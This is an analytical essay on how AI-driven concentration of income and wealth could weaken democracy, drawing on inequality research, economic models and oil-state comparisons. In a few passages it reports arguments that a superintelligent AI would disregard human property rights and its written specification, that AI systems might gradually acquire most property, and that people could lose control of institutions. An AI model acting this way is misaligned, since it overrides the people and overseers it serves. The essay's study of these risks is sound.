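Suppose the autocracy takes 40% of a group's income, the new tax would be 20%, the services are worth 10, and a revolt costs 12 and has a 30% chance of success. With an income of 100, the group expects to gain 9 from revolting, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't revolt. With an income of 200, it expects to gain 15, so it revolts. Its greater wealth should also improve its chance of winning. Industrial growth therefore makes democracy more likely even though it makes incomes less equal, while inequality in land makes democracy less likely because it strengthens the old elite.

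Ansell and Samuels contrast Britain in 1867, which had a Gini of 0.51 and was extending the vote, with China in 1880, where the Gini was only 0.24 because nearly everyone was equally poor. Sweden's inequality was also near its historical peak when the country democratised in the early twentieth century, and incomes became more equal afterwards. In Ansell and Samuels's statistical tests, income inequality made transitions to democracy more likely. Houle found no such effect, so the evidence is divided. Their theory also deals more with how autocracies end than with how democracies weaken.

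In *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy*, Ansell and Samuels (2018) looked at more than 100 countries since 1960. They found that inequality of income, land or wealth did not affect the quality of democracy on any of three well-known ratings. They argue that the rich have little reason to attack a system that protects their property, especially since elites often helped to design it.

This contradicts Rau and Stokes less than it seems to, because a rating of overall democratic quality reflects many changes besides power grabs by elected leaders. The United States, for example, had less inequality in the mid-twentieth century but denied many Black citizens an equal vote. Its democracy later improved in this respect while inequality rose. Inequality may also have become more dangerous recently. Writing for AFT, Rau and Stokes say it was not a very reliable predictor in the era of coups,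 and a study that starts in 1960 would average that era together with the present one. But Rau and Stokes's result may instead reflect something peculiar to one wave of erosion.

Other analyses have not settled the question. In a University of Nottingham thesis covering 140 countries from 1970 to 2020, Jia found that wealth inequality harms democracy and income inequality does not. The blog post *Does inequality undermine democracy?* compares countries with themselves over time and reports mixed results, with effects tiny even when statistically significant.

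### Rich democracies

In *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy* (2026), the sociologist Lane Kenworthy raises a simpler objection, that established democracies have hardly ever been overturned in countries with output above $10,000 per person. Aleman and Yang likewise found that a high level of development is by far the best guarantee that a democracy will survive. The breakdowns that Haggard and Kaufman studied happened in poor countries. Even the richest country on their first list, Suriname, had an output of only about $2,500 per person. Evidence from such countries may have little bearing on those that lead in AI.

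The answer depends partly on what counts as overturning a democracy. Hungary is well above Kenworthy's threshold, and no army has overthrown its government, but V-Dem scored it 0.32 out of 1 for liberal democracy in 2024, compared with 0.85 for Sweden. Rau and Stokes would count this as a serious loss, while a list of coups and collapses would miss it. Kenworthy's evidence does suggest that rich countries seldom become full dictatorships, and that final step matters most for lock-in.

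Kenworthy also doubts that growing fortunes have given rich Americans more power. The share of wealth held by the richest 0.001% rose from 1% in 1979 to 5% in the early 2020s, but the top 1% paid slightly more of their income in federal tax in the 2010s than in the 1980s. In California, the top 1%'s share of income rose from 10% to 24% between 1979 and 2015, and the state still taxes them more heavily than almost any other state does. Kenworthy suggests that each extra dollar adds less influence as fortunes grow. If so, the next trillion dollars of AI wealth might change policy very little. The danger that Rau and Stokes describe would remain, though, because voters can resent inequality and turn against their institutions even if the rich gain no influence.

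### What cross-country studies cannot settle

Rau and Stokes found the same association in more than 100 statistical models, using four sources for the Gini and leaving out each case of erosion in turn. A coding mistake or a single unusual country is therefore an unlikely explanation. But all of these models describe much the same 23 periods of erosion, so they are far from 100 independent tests.

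Inequality also changes slowly. A country's Gini may move by only a point or two in several years, which can be less than the measurement error. Comparisons of a country with itself over time can therefore easily miss a real effect. Inequality varies more between countries, but unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways. Whether a country counts as unequal can also depend on the measure. In Haggard and Kaufman's data, Nigeria is among the most unequal third of developing countries by owners' share of manufacturing income but among the most equal third by the Gini.

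Some other change could have caused both the inequality and the erosion. Stokes told the University of Chicago that globalisation and deregulation probably contributed to both. A factory closure, for instance, can widen the income gap and also make residents distrust the politicians who allowed it. *Poor and Powerless* (2018) addresses this problem by isolating changes in inequality that come from an outside source, as Eldes and colleagues did for American states. It concludes that income inequality reduces the political power and civil liberties of the poor relative to the rich, in both democracies and autocracies. This is better evidence of cause and effect, but unequal influence is different from the loss of free elections.

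Income may also be the wrong thing to measure. Ansell and Samuels report an average national Gini of about 41 for income and 74 for wealth, and wealth is harder to measure because the very rich hide some of it abroad. Neither figure shows who the rich and poor are. In Burundi, a Tutsi minority of about 15% long dominated the army, the civil service and the economy, and Haggard and Kaufman say that no standard measure captures this divide. *Ethnic Inequality and the Dismantling of Democracy* makes the same criticism of the wider research on inequality and democracy.

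### Equal autocracies and private fortunes

The Soviet Union had fairly equal incomes and was one of the most repressive states of the twentieth century. Several of its communist allies, including Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria, also fall in the most equal third of Haggard and Kaufman's Gini data. These countries show that equality alone cannot prevent or end authoritarian rule. This does not contradict Rau and Stokes, who studied only countries that were already democracies.

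The Soviet state kept incomes fairly equal by owning nearly all the factories and land. A few party leaders decided how to use them, and an income Gini does not measure that control. A critic who lost a state job had no private employer, publisher or donor to turn to. This is the best argument for letting people hold private fortunes. Someone who does not depend on the government for a living is freer to oppose it, and a wealthy person can also pay for newspapers, lawyers and opposition parties.

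Mexico's ruling party, in power for most of the twentieth century, lost the presidency in 2000. Haggard and Kaufman attribute this mainly to pressure from business elites and from an opposition party that wanted less redistribution. But wealthy people may defend their property without defending democracy. In Peru, business groups objected when Fujimori closed Congress but relented once he agreed to maintain a constitutional façade. In Russia, the privatisations of the 1990s created huge fortunes. After the government arrested the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky in 2003, most other billionaires kept out of politics, and the country later became a dictatorship.

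Fortunes are therefore a better check on the government when many people hold them and the state cannot easily take them away. AI fortunes might meet neither condition. A handful of companies could own most of the valuable systems, and they would need the government's permission to build power plants, export chips and sell to the army. Data centres are also as hard to move as land, so they are easy to tax or seize. Their owners might decide that supporting the government is safer than opposing it.

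### Applying the results to an AI economy

If Rau and Stokes's association were entirely causal, a rise of ten Gini points in the United States would increase the chance that the country is in a period of erosion in a given year from 8.4% to about 15%. That level of inequality is within the range of their data, since South Africa is far more unequal. At a Gini of 75, their formula gives about 52%, but no democracy they studied was nearly that unequal. Beyond the range of their data, the risk might rise faster than the formula predicts, or it might level off, as Kenworthy expects the influence of money to do.

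The speed of a change in inequality could matter as much as its size. Most of the differences between countries in these data built up over generations, while AI might shift incomes within a few years. Russia in the 1990s is a closer comparison, but its economy collapsed at the same time, so nobody can say how much inequality contributed to the democratic decline that followed.

AI would also make countries richer, which should help if wealth protects democracy, but the source of the wealth may matter. SSRC's *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution* accepts that income matters more than inequality for democratic survival, but questions whether democracy could last in an unequal country with a narrow economy, such as Saudi Arabia. A country that earned most of its income from a few AI companies might be more like an oil state than like today's rich democracies.

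Of these measures, Houle's comes closest to what people fear from AI, because it tracks how much income goes to owners instead of workers. Its link with the breakdown of democracy is a reason to take that fear seriously. However, employers in every country he studied still needed workers, who could strike or protest as the Bolivians did. Even if owners received nearly all income before taxes and benefits, redistribution could keep disposable incomes fairly equal, and the Gini that Rau and Stokes used would barely change. At the extreme, an elected government might own all the AI systems and pay every citizen the same amount. The Gini would then be zero and the estimated risk of erosion from the formula would be below 1%, although the government would control as much of the economy as the Soviet leadership did.

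## How fast AI progress could concentrate income and wealth

An AI boom could make incomes less equal by moving income from workers to the owners of capital, such as machines, software, buildings and companies. It could also concentrate the ownership of that capital. If every citizen owned the same amount of capital, a fall in labour's share of income would not by itself widen the gap between rich and poor. Concentrated ownership also adds little to inequality when the assets earn little. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out that two firms produce 60% to 80% of America's carrots, which hardly affects inequality because carrots are a small part of the economy. They expect AI to make capital the source of nearly all income while its ownership becomes more concentrated.

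### Whether machines replace workers or need them

Workers in rich countries have historically received 60% to 80% of national income, and owners the rest. Whether these shares change as machines multiply depends on how easily firms can use machines in place of people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, e. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, e is about 2. If they use only 6% more, e is about 0.6. The standard formula is

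capital income / labour income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^r, where r = (e − 1)/e

Here K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, and a reflects how heavily production relies on capital. If K/L starts at 1, a is also capital's starting share of income.

Suppose capital's share of income starts at 40% and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold. At the start, owners receive 67 cents for every dollar that workers receive. If e is 2, r is 0.5, and owners' income rises to $6.67 for every dollar of wages, or about 87% of the total. If e is 0.6, r is about −0.67, and owners' income falls to 3 cents for every dollar of wages, or about 3% of the total. If e is exactly 1, capital's share stays at 40% however much capital grows.

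With an elasticity of 0.6, the owners' combined income falls by about 85%, even though they own a hundred times as much. Trammell and Patel compare them to owners of oases in a desert. Anyone who digs a new oasis earns more, but if all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls. Machines lose value in the same way if there are too few workers to operate them.

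Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. In the example with an elasticity of 2, output per worker rises about 21-fold and wages rise 4.6-fold. With an elasticity of 0.6, output only doubles and wages rise 3.3-fold. Workers therefore earn more in the economy where their share collapses, although they fall far behind the owners. But if robots became perfect substitutes for people, wages could not exceed the cost of having a robot do the same job.

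Most evidence so far puts the elasticity below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. They also note that inventors mostly try to save labour, which makes sense only if firms are short of labour rather than capital. If a firm had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient.

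These estimates come from economies in which every supply chain still needs people somewhere. AI could raise the elasticity by letting firms add machines without adding people to run them. It could also raise the parameter *a* by taking over tasks that previously only people could do. If the elasticity were 1, a rise in *a* from 0.4 to 0.6 would lift capital's share from 40% to 60% with no new machines.

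### Why ownership could become more concentrated

In his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more than the poor and earn better returns, and that only strong redistribution or shocks such as large wars interrupt this. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because more capital lowered owners' returns and raised everyone else's wages. Full automation would remove this check on inequality. By full automation they mean that machines are plentiful and can produce every good or a close substitute for it. People might still work, but the economy would not depend on them.

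Incomes would then follow the distribution of wealth. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. If every kind of capital earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to around 0.75. The highest income Gini they found for any country in any year was 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

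Trammell and Patel expect the true figure to be higher, because different people own different kinds of capital. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to building robots. Company shares should gain much more from automation. In 2023, the richest 1% of Americans owned 54% of the public shares that households held, and the poorest half owned 1%, which implies a Gini for share ownership of about 0.9 or more. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they think the income Gini might settle at around 0.95.

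Returns will probably differ between people, because some of the best investments are open only to the rich. Young companies often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, when only founders, early employees and private investors can own them. An American saving for retirement can't buy shares in such a company directly, but a sovereign wealth fund can. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. A company may not want to publish the details, because competitors would read them too. If sending experts to check the technology costs $1 million, a fund investing $500 million can easily afford it, but someone with $5,000 can't.

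Companies go public largely to reach more investors. If a few people held nearly all the wealth, companies would have less reason to do so. AI could also have the opposite effect, by making it cheaper to value companies or to pool small savings. Trammell and Patel doubt that this would close the gap entirely.

Even a modest difference in returns has a large effect on shares of wealth over time. Suppose a group holds 30% of all wealth and earns 15% a year, while everyone else earns 10%, and both reinvest everything. After twenty years, the group's wealth has grown 16.4-fold and everyone else's 6.7-fold, so the group holds about 51%. After forty years it holds 72%. But if the group spent a third of its returns each year, its wealth would grow at 10% like everyone else's and its share would stay at 30%. Over the long run, the largest fortunes would therefore belong to rich people who save most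 of what they earn.

Today, new entrepreneurs regularly become richer than the heirs to old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once AI systems do the work of founding companies, because the profits would go to whoever owned the systems. Heirs could still waste their fortunes, but they would then have no wages to rebuild them with. Rich parents who foresaw this might put their wealth into trusts that limit what their descendants can spend.

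### Work that only people can do

Robots may never be able to replace people whose customers want a human being. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell gives the strongest version of this objection before arguing against it. He imagines consumers whose satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human services, and e is here the mathematical constant 2.718. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, so these consumers could live quite happily without human services. But the extra benefit of machine-made goods shrinks quickly as they pile up. With one unit of each, consumers spend 9% of their money on human services. With five units of machine-made goods they spend 52%, and with ten units 99%. Labour's share approaches 100% because human services are the only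 thing still scarce.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, calls the work that customers want people to do the "relational sector". It could include many ordinary jobs. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he gave the example of a doctor whose paperwork AI takes over but whose patients still want to hear a diagnosis from a person. He also described an experiment in which people paid real money for an art print. They valued a unique print much more if they thought a person had made it. When they learned there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell sharply, while the price of the AI-made print did not change. The premium for human work seems to depend on a feeling of connection with the artist, which may be hard to reproduce across a whole economy.

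Trammell doubts that such preferences will keep labour's share high. Beachfront land and patented products can also be scarce, and the income from them goes to their owners. Time is limited too, so an evening at a concert means giving up whatever entertainment machines could provide. His main argument is that people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that everyone would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Today, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US output, and wages in that sector amount to less than 0.6% of US output.

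Machines can also multiply without taking a growing share of income, as happened in computing. In the interview with Patel, he and Trammell noted that the share of the economy spent on computing had fallen even as the number of transistors grew enormously, because each one became less valuable. That trend may be changing, since a leading AI chip from three years ago now costs more to rent than it did then. Trammell thinks labour's share of income will most likely fall but grants that it could go either way. Even if it doesn't fall, most wages might go to a few star performers, which would do little for equality.

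Some economists appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss*, discussed on the online forum LessWrong, argues that this guarantees only that human labour keeps some value, and does not determine the wage, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

### Limits to the growth of capital

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share but doubts that it will approach 100%. For that to happen, either labour must become worthless or capital must keep growing faster than labour without limit. Capital keeps growing only as long as new machines earn enough to make saving worthwhile. Fast progress makes this harder because last year's machines become obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3%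 return on top, a new machine must earn at least 33% a year. A robot factory that could build a copy of itself in a year would easily earn that much at first, but Albrecht argues that it would have to keep doing so however many factories already existed, even if land or energy ran short.

Capital's share might then level off at 70% or 80%. This is a good objection to the prediction that labour's share will fall to zero, but a much weaker one to the political worry, because no modern democracy has had owners receive anywhere near 75% of income.

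### Cheap goods, competition and taxes

Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, asks why it would matter who owned the robots if they could give everyone everything they wanted. He points out that 81% of the US population worked in agriculture in 1810 and 1% does now. Food became cheap, and people moved into better-paid jobs that nobody in 1810 could have predicted. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* responds to a similar argument from the investor Garry Tan, who trusts open markets to spread the benefits. Mowshowitz objects that someone with neither wages nor capital can't pay, however far prices fall. But he adds that a society that rich could support everyone with a very small tax, and he sees nothing wrong with great inequality if people live well and the political system is stable.

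The value of political influence, unlike that of food, depends on how much other people have. Trammell lists legal services, marketing, political persuasion and military equipment as goods that people buy partly to outdo a rival. If AI made lobbying a hundred times cheaper, ordinary citizens could buy more of it, but so could billionaires, who would keep their advantage. Cheap goods could therefore end poverty without making political power more equal.

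Competition among AI companies would limit each company's profits. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried, and relatively little to the railways' owners and engineers. Something similar could happen if several companies sold equally good AI systems and had to keep cutting their prices. The gains would then go to customers and to firms that used AI, probably producing several large fortunes instead of one enormous one. But those firms also belong to shareholders, so competition would not stop income from moving towards owners in general.

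Voters could also tax the owners. Trammell and Patel think this should be easier after full automation, as long as democracy survives, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work. Albrecht answers that while labour still matters, a tax on capital may lower wages. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. If the government takes half of their returns, they will invest only in projects that earn at least 10% before tax, so firms build fewer machines and wages fall. However, his argument leaves out how the government spends the money, and payments to workers could make up for some or all of their loss.

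LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) compares today's fears with those of Karl Marx, who saw wages falling and capital becoming more concentrated, and expected a crisis. Wages later rose and political power spread, which LawAI credits to liberal institutions' ability to correct such problems. The comparison is encouraging, but those improvements came when employers needed workers, and full automation would end that need.

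### Whether the inequality would be permanent

In 2026, writers on AI argued about whether such fortunes could last forever. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes and recommends a future in which the United States and China act to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, says the scenario begins in a world heading for either catastrophe or "permanent techno-oligarchy". The plan is meant to avoid both. But in the scenario's epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space and can sell them. Those who were rich before AGI end up with far more than everyone else, though even the poorest live very well by today's standards.

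In July, critics on LessWrong objected that the plan would still create a permanent underclass. They argued that once everyone has a comfortable home, extra resources might buy extra years of life, so a person with a thousandth of the resources might die far sooner. They compared the plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control. They suggested banning the sale of claims, or handing out resources over many centuries so that the distribution when AGI arrives would not settle everything. Others doubted that ordinary people could keep even a small share, because the rich would use their wealth to change the laws in their favour. An author from the AI Futures Project replied that the epilogue only sketched possible solutions and that, in practice, people should mostly leave such problems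 to wise enough AI systems.

Other writers doubt that today's property rights would survive. *On Owning Galaxies*, a post from January 2026, argues that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to respect human property, and that one that truly cared about humanity would not preserve whatever distribution of wealth it found. One reader replied that companies are training AI systems to follow a written specification, not to redistribute everything according to their own judgement, and that such systems might well uphold existing claims. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that if the law let AI systems own property, they would probably be the best investors and would gradually acquire most of it.

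In an earlier essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander had doubted that such inequality would be permanent. Voters who tolerate billionaires today might refuse to live forever under immortal, unemployed ones, and could tax their wealth until it grew more slowly than the economy. He thought this fairly likely. Large families have broken up many fortunes in the past, but he expected them to matter less, because at a return of 15% a year each of four heirs could rebuild the original fortune in about ten years. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he calls rule by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and abundance for all.

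A fortune lasts only as long as someone enforces the owner's claim to it, so nobody can judge its permanence by the rate of return alone. Past fortunes ended when revolutionaries seized land, governments defaulted or voters raised taxes. For inequality to become permanent, the rich would need a government or an AI system that protected their property indefinitely and that nobody else could replace. Permanent economic inequality would therefore probably require some kind of political lock-in, so we cannot simply assume that it would cause lock-in. However, even a few decades of very unequal wealth could help bring lock-in about.

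### Jobs, wages and ownership so far

AI has not yet caused broad job losses. In the June interview, Imas cited recent work by the Budget Lab at Yale and said that "you really have to squint to see anything happening", even in software engineering. The share of Americans of prime working age who had jobs was higher than at almost any time except around 2000. Demand for senior software engineers had, if anything, risen, and hiring of junior developers was still growing, but slightly below its earlier trend.

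AI may affect younger workers first. Using American payroll records, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen relative to employment in less exposed jobs. Such a gap can appear without mass layoffs if firms keep experienced staff and hire fewer beginners. It can also have other causes, such as higher interest rates or too much hiring during the pandemic.

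Company announcements are unreliable evidence of why layoffs happen. Imas worries that managers may dismiss workers just to show that their firm has adopted AI, even if this leaves the firm worse off. Some firms reportedly count how much AI text their employees generate, which doesn't show whether the text is useful. Firms are slower to rely on AI where a single mistake can ruin the product. A company will hesitate to replace its lawyer with an AI system that is usually right, and licensing rules may require a human lawyer anyway. If AI does nine-tenths of a job, the worker can concentrate on the remaining tenth and produce more. Employers may then hire more people if lower prices attract enough new customers.

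Labour's overall share of income is also disputed. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share of income in US business outside farming recently reached 44%. Imas mentions research suggesting that labour's share has not fallen at all under consistent accounting rules. In any case, much of the measured change came before modern AI. Imas complains that researchers lack basic data, including how much more customers would pay for human service and which jobs firms are creating or eliminating.

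The effect of automation on wages can take years to appear. Imas describes how American telephone companies replaced their operators with machines between 1920 and 1940, although the technology existed from the start. Most operators found other work but earned less. A similar change today might push many people into worse jobs while barely changing the unemployment rate, so low unemployment does not rule out growing inequality.

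Ownership of AI companies is already concentrated, though not in the hands of a single family or government. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose shares anyone can buy. OpenAI is private. It once capped its early investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profits going to its nonprofit parent. A restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap and left the nonprofit with about 26% of the company, Microsoft with about 27%, and employees and other investors with the rest. Later funding rounds have probably reduced those stakes. Anyone with a fund that tracks the stock market therefore owns a little of OpenAI through Microsoft, but 42% of Americans had no shares of any kind in 2022.

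### Why speed matters

A slow shift of income towards capital would give governments time to respond. Elections usually take place every few years, a major tax law can take years to write and put into effect, and retraining as a nurse takes several years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls the general problem "asymmetric acceleration". AI might compress a century of technological progress into a decade, but people would not think, learn or negotiate ten times faster. For decision-making, this would be like living through a century of change at its normal pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

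Institutions can be slow even in an emergency. In 2020, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine nearly a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' notice. A delay of a few weeks might not matter much in tax policy, but a delay of a few years could, especially if wealth were growing quickly.

Suppose again that a group holds 30% of all wealth, and that a government takes four years to pass and enforce a new tax. If the group earns 15% a year and everyone else earns 10%, its share rises to 34% over those four years. If AI lets the group double its wealth every year while everyone else still earns 10%, its share reaches 82%. The government would then be trying to tax a group that owned most of the economy and could spend far more than before on fighting the tax.

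Governments sometimes respond better to sudden changes than to slow ones. When COVID struck, they sent money to households quickly because the emergency was obvious. Imas thinks that even a rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points could produce a similar response if it happened fast enough. A slow drift into lower-paid work might never produce one, because there would be no single moment when voters demanded action. Some policies also take longer to work than others. A guaranteed minimum income could help people as soon as it became law, while giving everyone shares in AI companies might take years to provide much income. A country that waited for clear evidence of job losses would still have time to support the workers affected, but it might be too late to give them a substantial part of the wealth.

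## What citizens lose when the state no longer needs their work

Rulers have always depended on other people to grow food, pay taxes and fight wars. Those people could refuse to cooperate by striking, hiding their income or deserting. On one view of history, citizens won many of their rights because rulers needed their cooperation and couldn't easily force it. If AI did their work instead, governments would have less reason to respect those rights.

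In South Africa under apartheid, Black people couldn't vote in national elections, but the mines and factories couldn't run without them. CORE Econ, an economics textbook, describes how strikes and protests in the mid and late 1980s convinced many white business owners that apartheid had to end. The government gave in and released Nelson Mandela from prison.

People whose work is needed don't always have rights. Enslaved people on American cotton plantations produced enormous wealth, which gave their owners a stronger reason to keep them enslaved. Southern states took the vote away from most Black men around 1900, while landowners still relied on their labour. Work gives people leverage only if they can withhold it, and to do that they usually need to organise or have somewhere else to go.

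Taxpayers have leverage for a similar reason. A government that relies on millions of people to report their income honestly has to keep most of them reasonably content. The Independent Media Institute claims in *Democracy depends on broad based taxation history is clear about that* (2026) that broad taxation tends to spread power more widely, and contrasts governments that depend on it with regimes that lived on war booty, royal estates or slave labour. Causation could also run the other way, since people may pay taxes more willingly if they can vote the government out.

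### Three versions of the argument

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Countries with a lot of oil or minerals often have worse governments and slower growth than similar countries without them, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes engineers' salaries gains from good universities and honest courts. A software company that needs programmers offers them free meals and does their laundry. If AI brings in the money instead, spending on people no longer pays, so the government would have less reason to fund schools even if parents still wanted human teachers.

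In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues that AI and robots could, for the first time, end the mutual dependence between owners and workers. A feudal lord had enormous power over his peasants but needed them to grow his food, and he also needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. Factory owners need workers and managers. Without this dependence, the rich would have no material interest in other people's health or education. They would have no reason to support a basic income and might dismantle public schools, healthcare and pensions.

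Carvalho gives the example of a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays its workers and spends the profits on food and household staff, and the government taxes the family at several of these steps. Suppose the family converts the factory to make robots, which then grow its food and clean its house. The government no longer has any sales or wages to tax. Carvalho presents this future as an unlikely catastrophe, and he may underestimate governments, which could tax the land, the robots or the electricity instead. But they would have to do so against the wishes of people who no longer needed much from the rest of society.

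Both of these accounts involve powerful people who stop caring about everyone else, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without anyone intending it. For example, a company replaces its staff with AI because a competitor did. A ministry asks an AI system to draft a regulation, and later its officials have to ask the system what the regulation means. Each decision makes sense to the person who takes it, but together they leave institutions that run without people and so do not need to serve them.

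Kulveit and colleagues add that fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, if people lose their wages, the government can support them with taxes on AI, but citizens would then depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their work. Voters could still insist on good treatment, but only through elections. *Gradual Disempowerment* also considers a future in which even politicians and the rich can no longer direct the AI systems that act for them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give institutions time to adapt.

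The accounts differ over who ends up in control. Drago and Laine point to governments and AI companies, Carvalho points to a small wealthy elite, and Kulveit and colleagues think it might be nobody. Their version could still produce authoritarian lock-in without any dictator planning it. Removing a bad ruler would help much less in that case, because the successor would face the same pressures.

### Why the threat of revolt matters

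In all three accounts, citizens would find it harder to threaten those in power. Carvalho builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's account of elites that extend the vote to avoid revolution. An elite that faces unrest can make concessions or use force, and it will tend to choose whichever leaves it better off.

Suppose concessions would cost the elite 20% of its income. Repression would cost 10% and have a one in four chance of failing, in which case the elite would lose another 80%. The expected cost of repression is 10% plus a quarter of 80%, or 30%, so concessions are cheaper. Now suppose AI surveillance and automated weapons reduce the cost of repression to 4% and its chance of failure to one in fifty. Its expected cost falls to 5.6%, well below the 20% cost of concessions, and the elite no longer has a financial reason to make those concessions.

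Strikes would lose their force as well. If workers produce most of what a country sells, a general strike costs owners a fortune every day. If AI and robots produce 98% of it, the owners may hardly notice. The few people who might still do essential work, such as repairing power stations, could have enormous leverage, but buying the loyalty of 10,000 technicians costs much less than satisfying 100 million workers.

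Inequality matters more once the state no longer needs people's work. Today, a nurse without savings still has some power because her hospital needs her. When nobody needs her work, her position depends on what she owns and what the government gives her. Suppose two countries are fully automated, but in one every adult owns an equal share of the AI companies, while in the other a thousand families own nearly all of them. People in both countries have lost the power to strike, but those in the equal country still have their own incomes and can fund opposition to the government. In the unequal country, most people live on payments that the government could stop with a single order.

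The equal country isn't safe either, because a government could seize everyone's shares. But it would have to take property from millions of people at once, and a would-be dictator would have fewer rich allies to pay for the attempt.

Elites have also shared power for reasons other than fear. Carvalho acknowledges in a footnote that competition within the elite played a part. In Britain in 1867, a Conservative government gave many working men the vote partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. Rival politicians might still seek ordinary people's votes even if employers no longer needed their work. This would help citizens only where the elite was divided and elections still decided who governed.

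### What oil states show

Oil states, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest existing comparison because their governments can earn a great deal while most citizens contribute little to that income. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar association, but other commodities did not. This is roughly what the theory predicts if commodities such as crops require more workers.

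Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited evidence for each. Oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, pays for stronger security forces, and makes countries richer without the social and cultural changes that usually accompany growth and tend to encourage democracy. AI could easily reproduce the first two effects. The third applies less well to the countries that lead in AI, which mostly had educated, urban populations long before AI.

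In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this research, objecting that oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways unrelated to oil. Several Gulf monarchies, for instance, were authoritarian before anyone drilled there. Haber and Menaldo collected data going back long before most countries produced oil and compared each country with itself over time. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their tests suggested the opposite.

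Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the long period hid an important change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of the industry and began to receive the money. Andersen and Ross found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely only after this change. If they are right, it matters a great deal who receives the income from AI. A government that owned the AI systems would be more like an oil state of the 1980s than a government that taxed many private firms would be.

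*Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes another exception, Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America had been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to democratise if they had oil. He argues that in very unequal countries, oil money lets the government help the poor without taxing the rich, so the rich have less reason to fear democracy. AI would have this effect only if the government received the money from AI without taking it from wealthy owners. If a few families owned the AI companies, the government would have to tax the people best placed to resist.

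More recent evidence suggests that oil's effect on a country's politics depends on what kind of government the country has when the money arrives. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. Norway, the best-known example, had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press when it found oil. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, more than $300,000 per person.

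Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, and they expect that share to rise as AI takes over people's work. But their own figures show that a government's source of revenue is a poor guide to how it treats its people. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway is one of the world's richest and freest countries, while about three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

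Autocracies also differ in how much their citizens benefit from resource wealth. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and neither changed rulers in that time. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per 1,000, and a small group around the president kept most of the money. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did.

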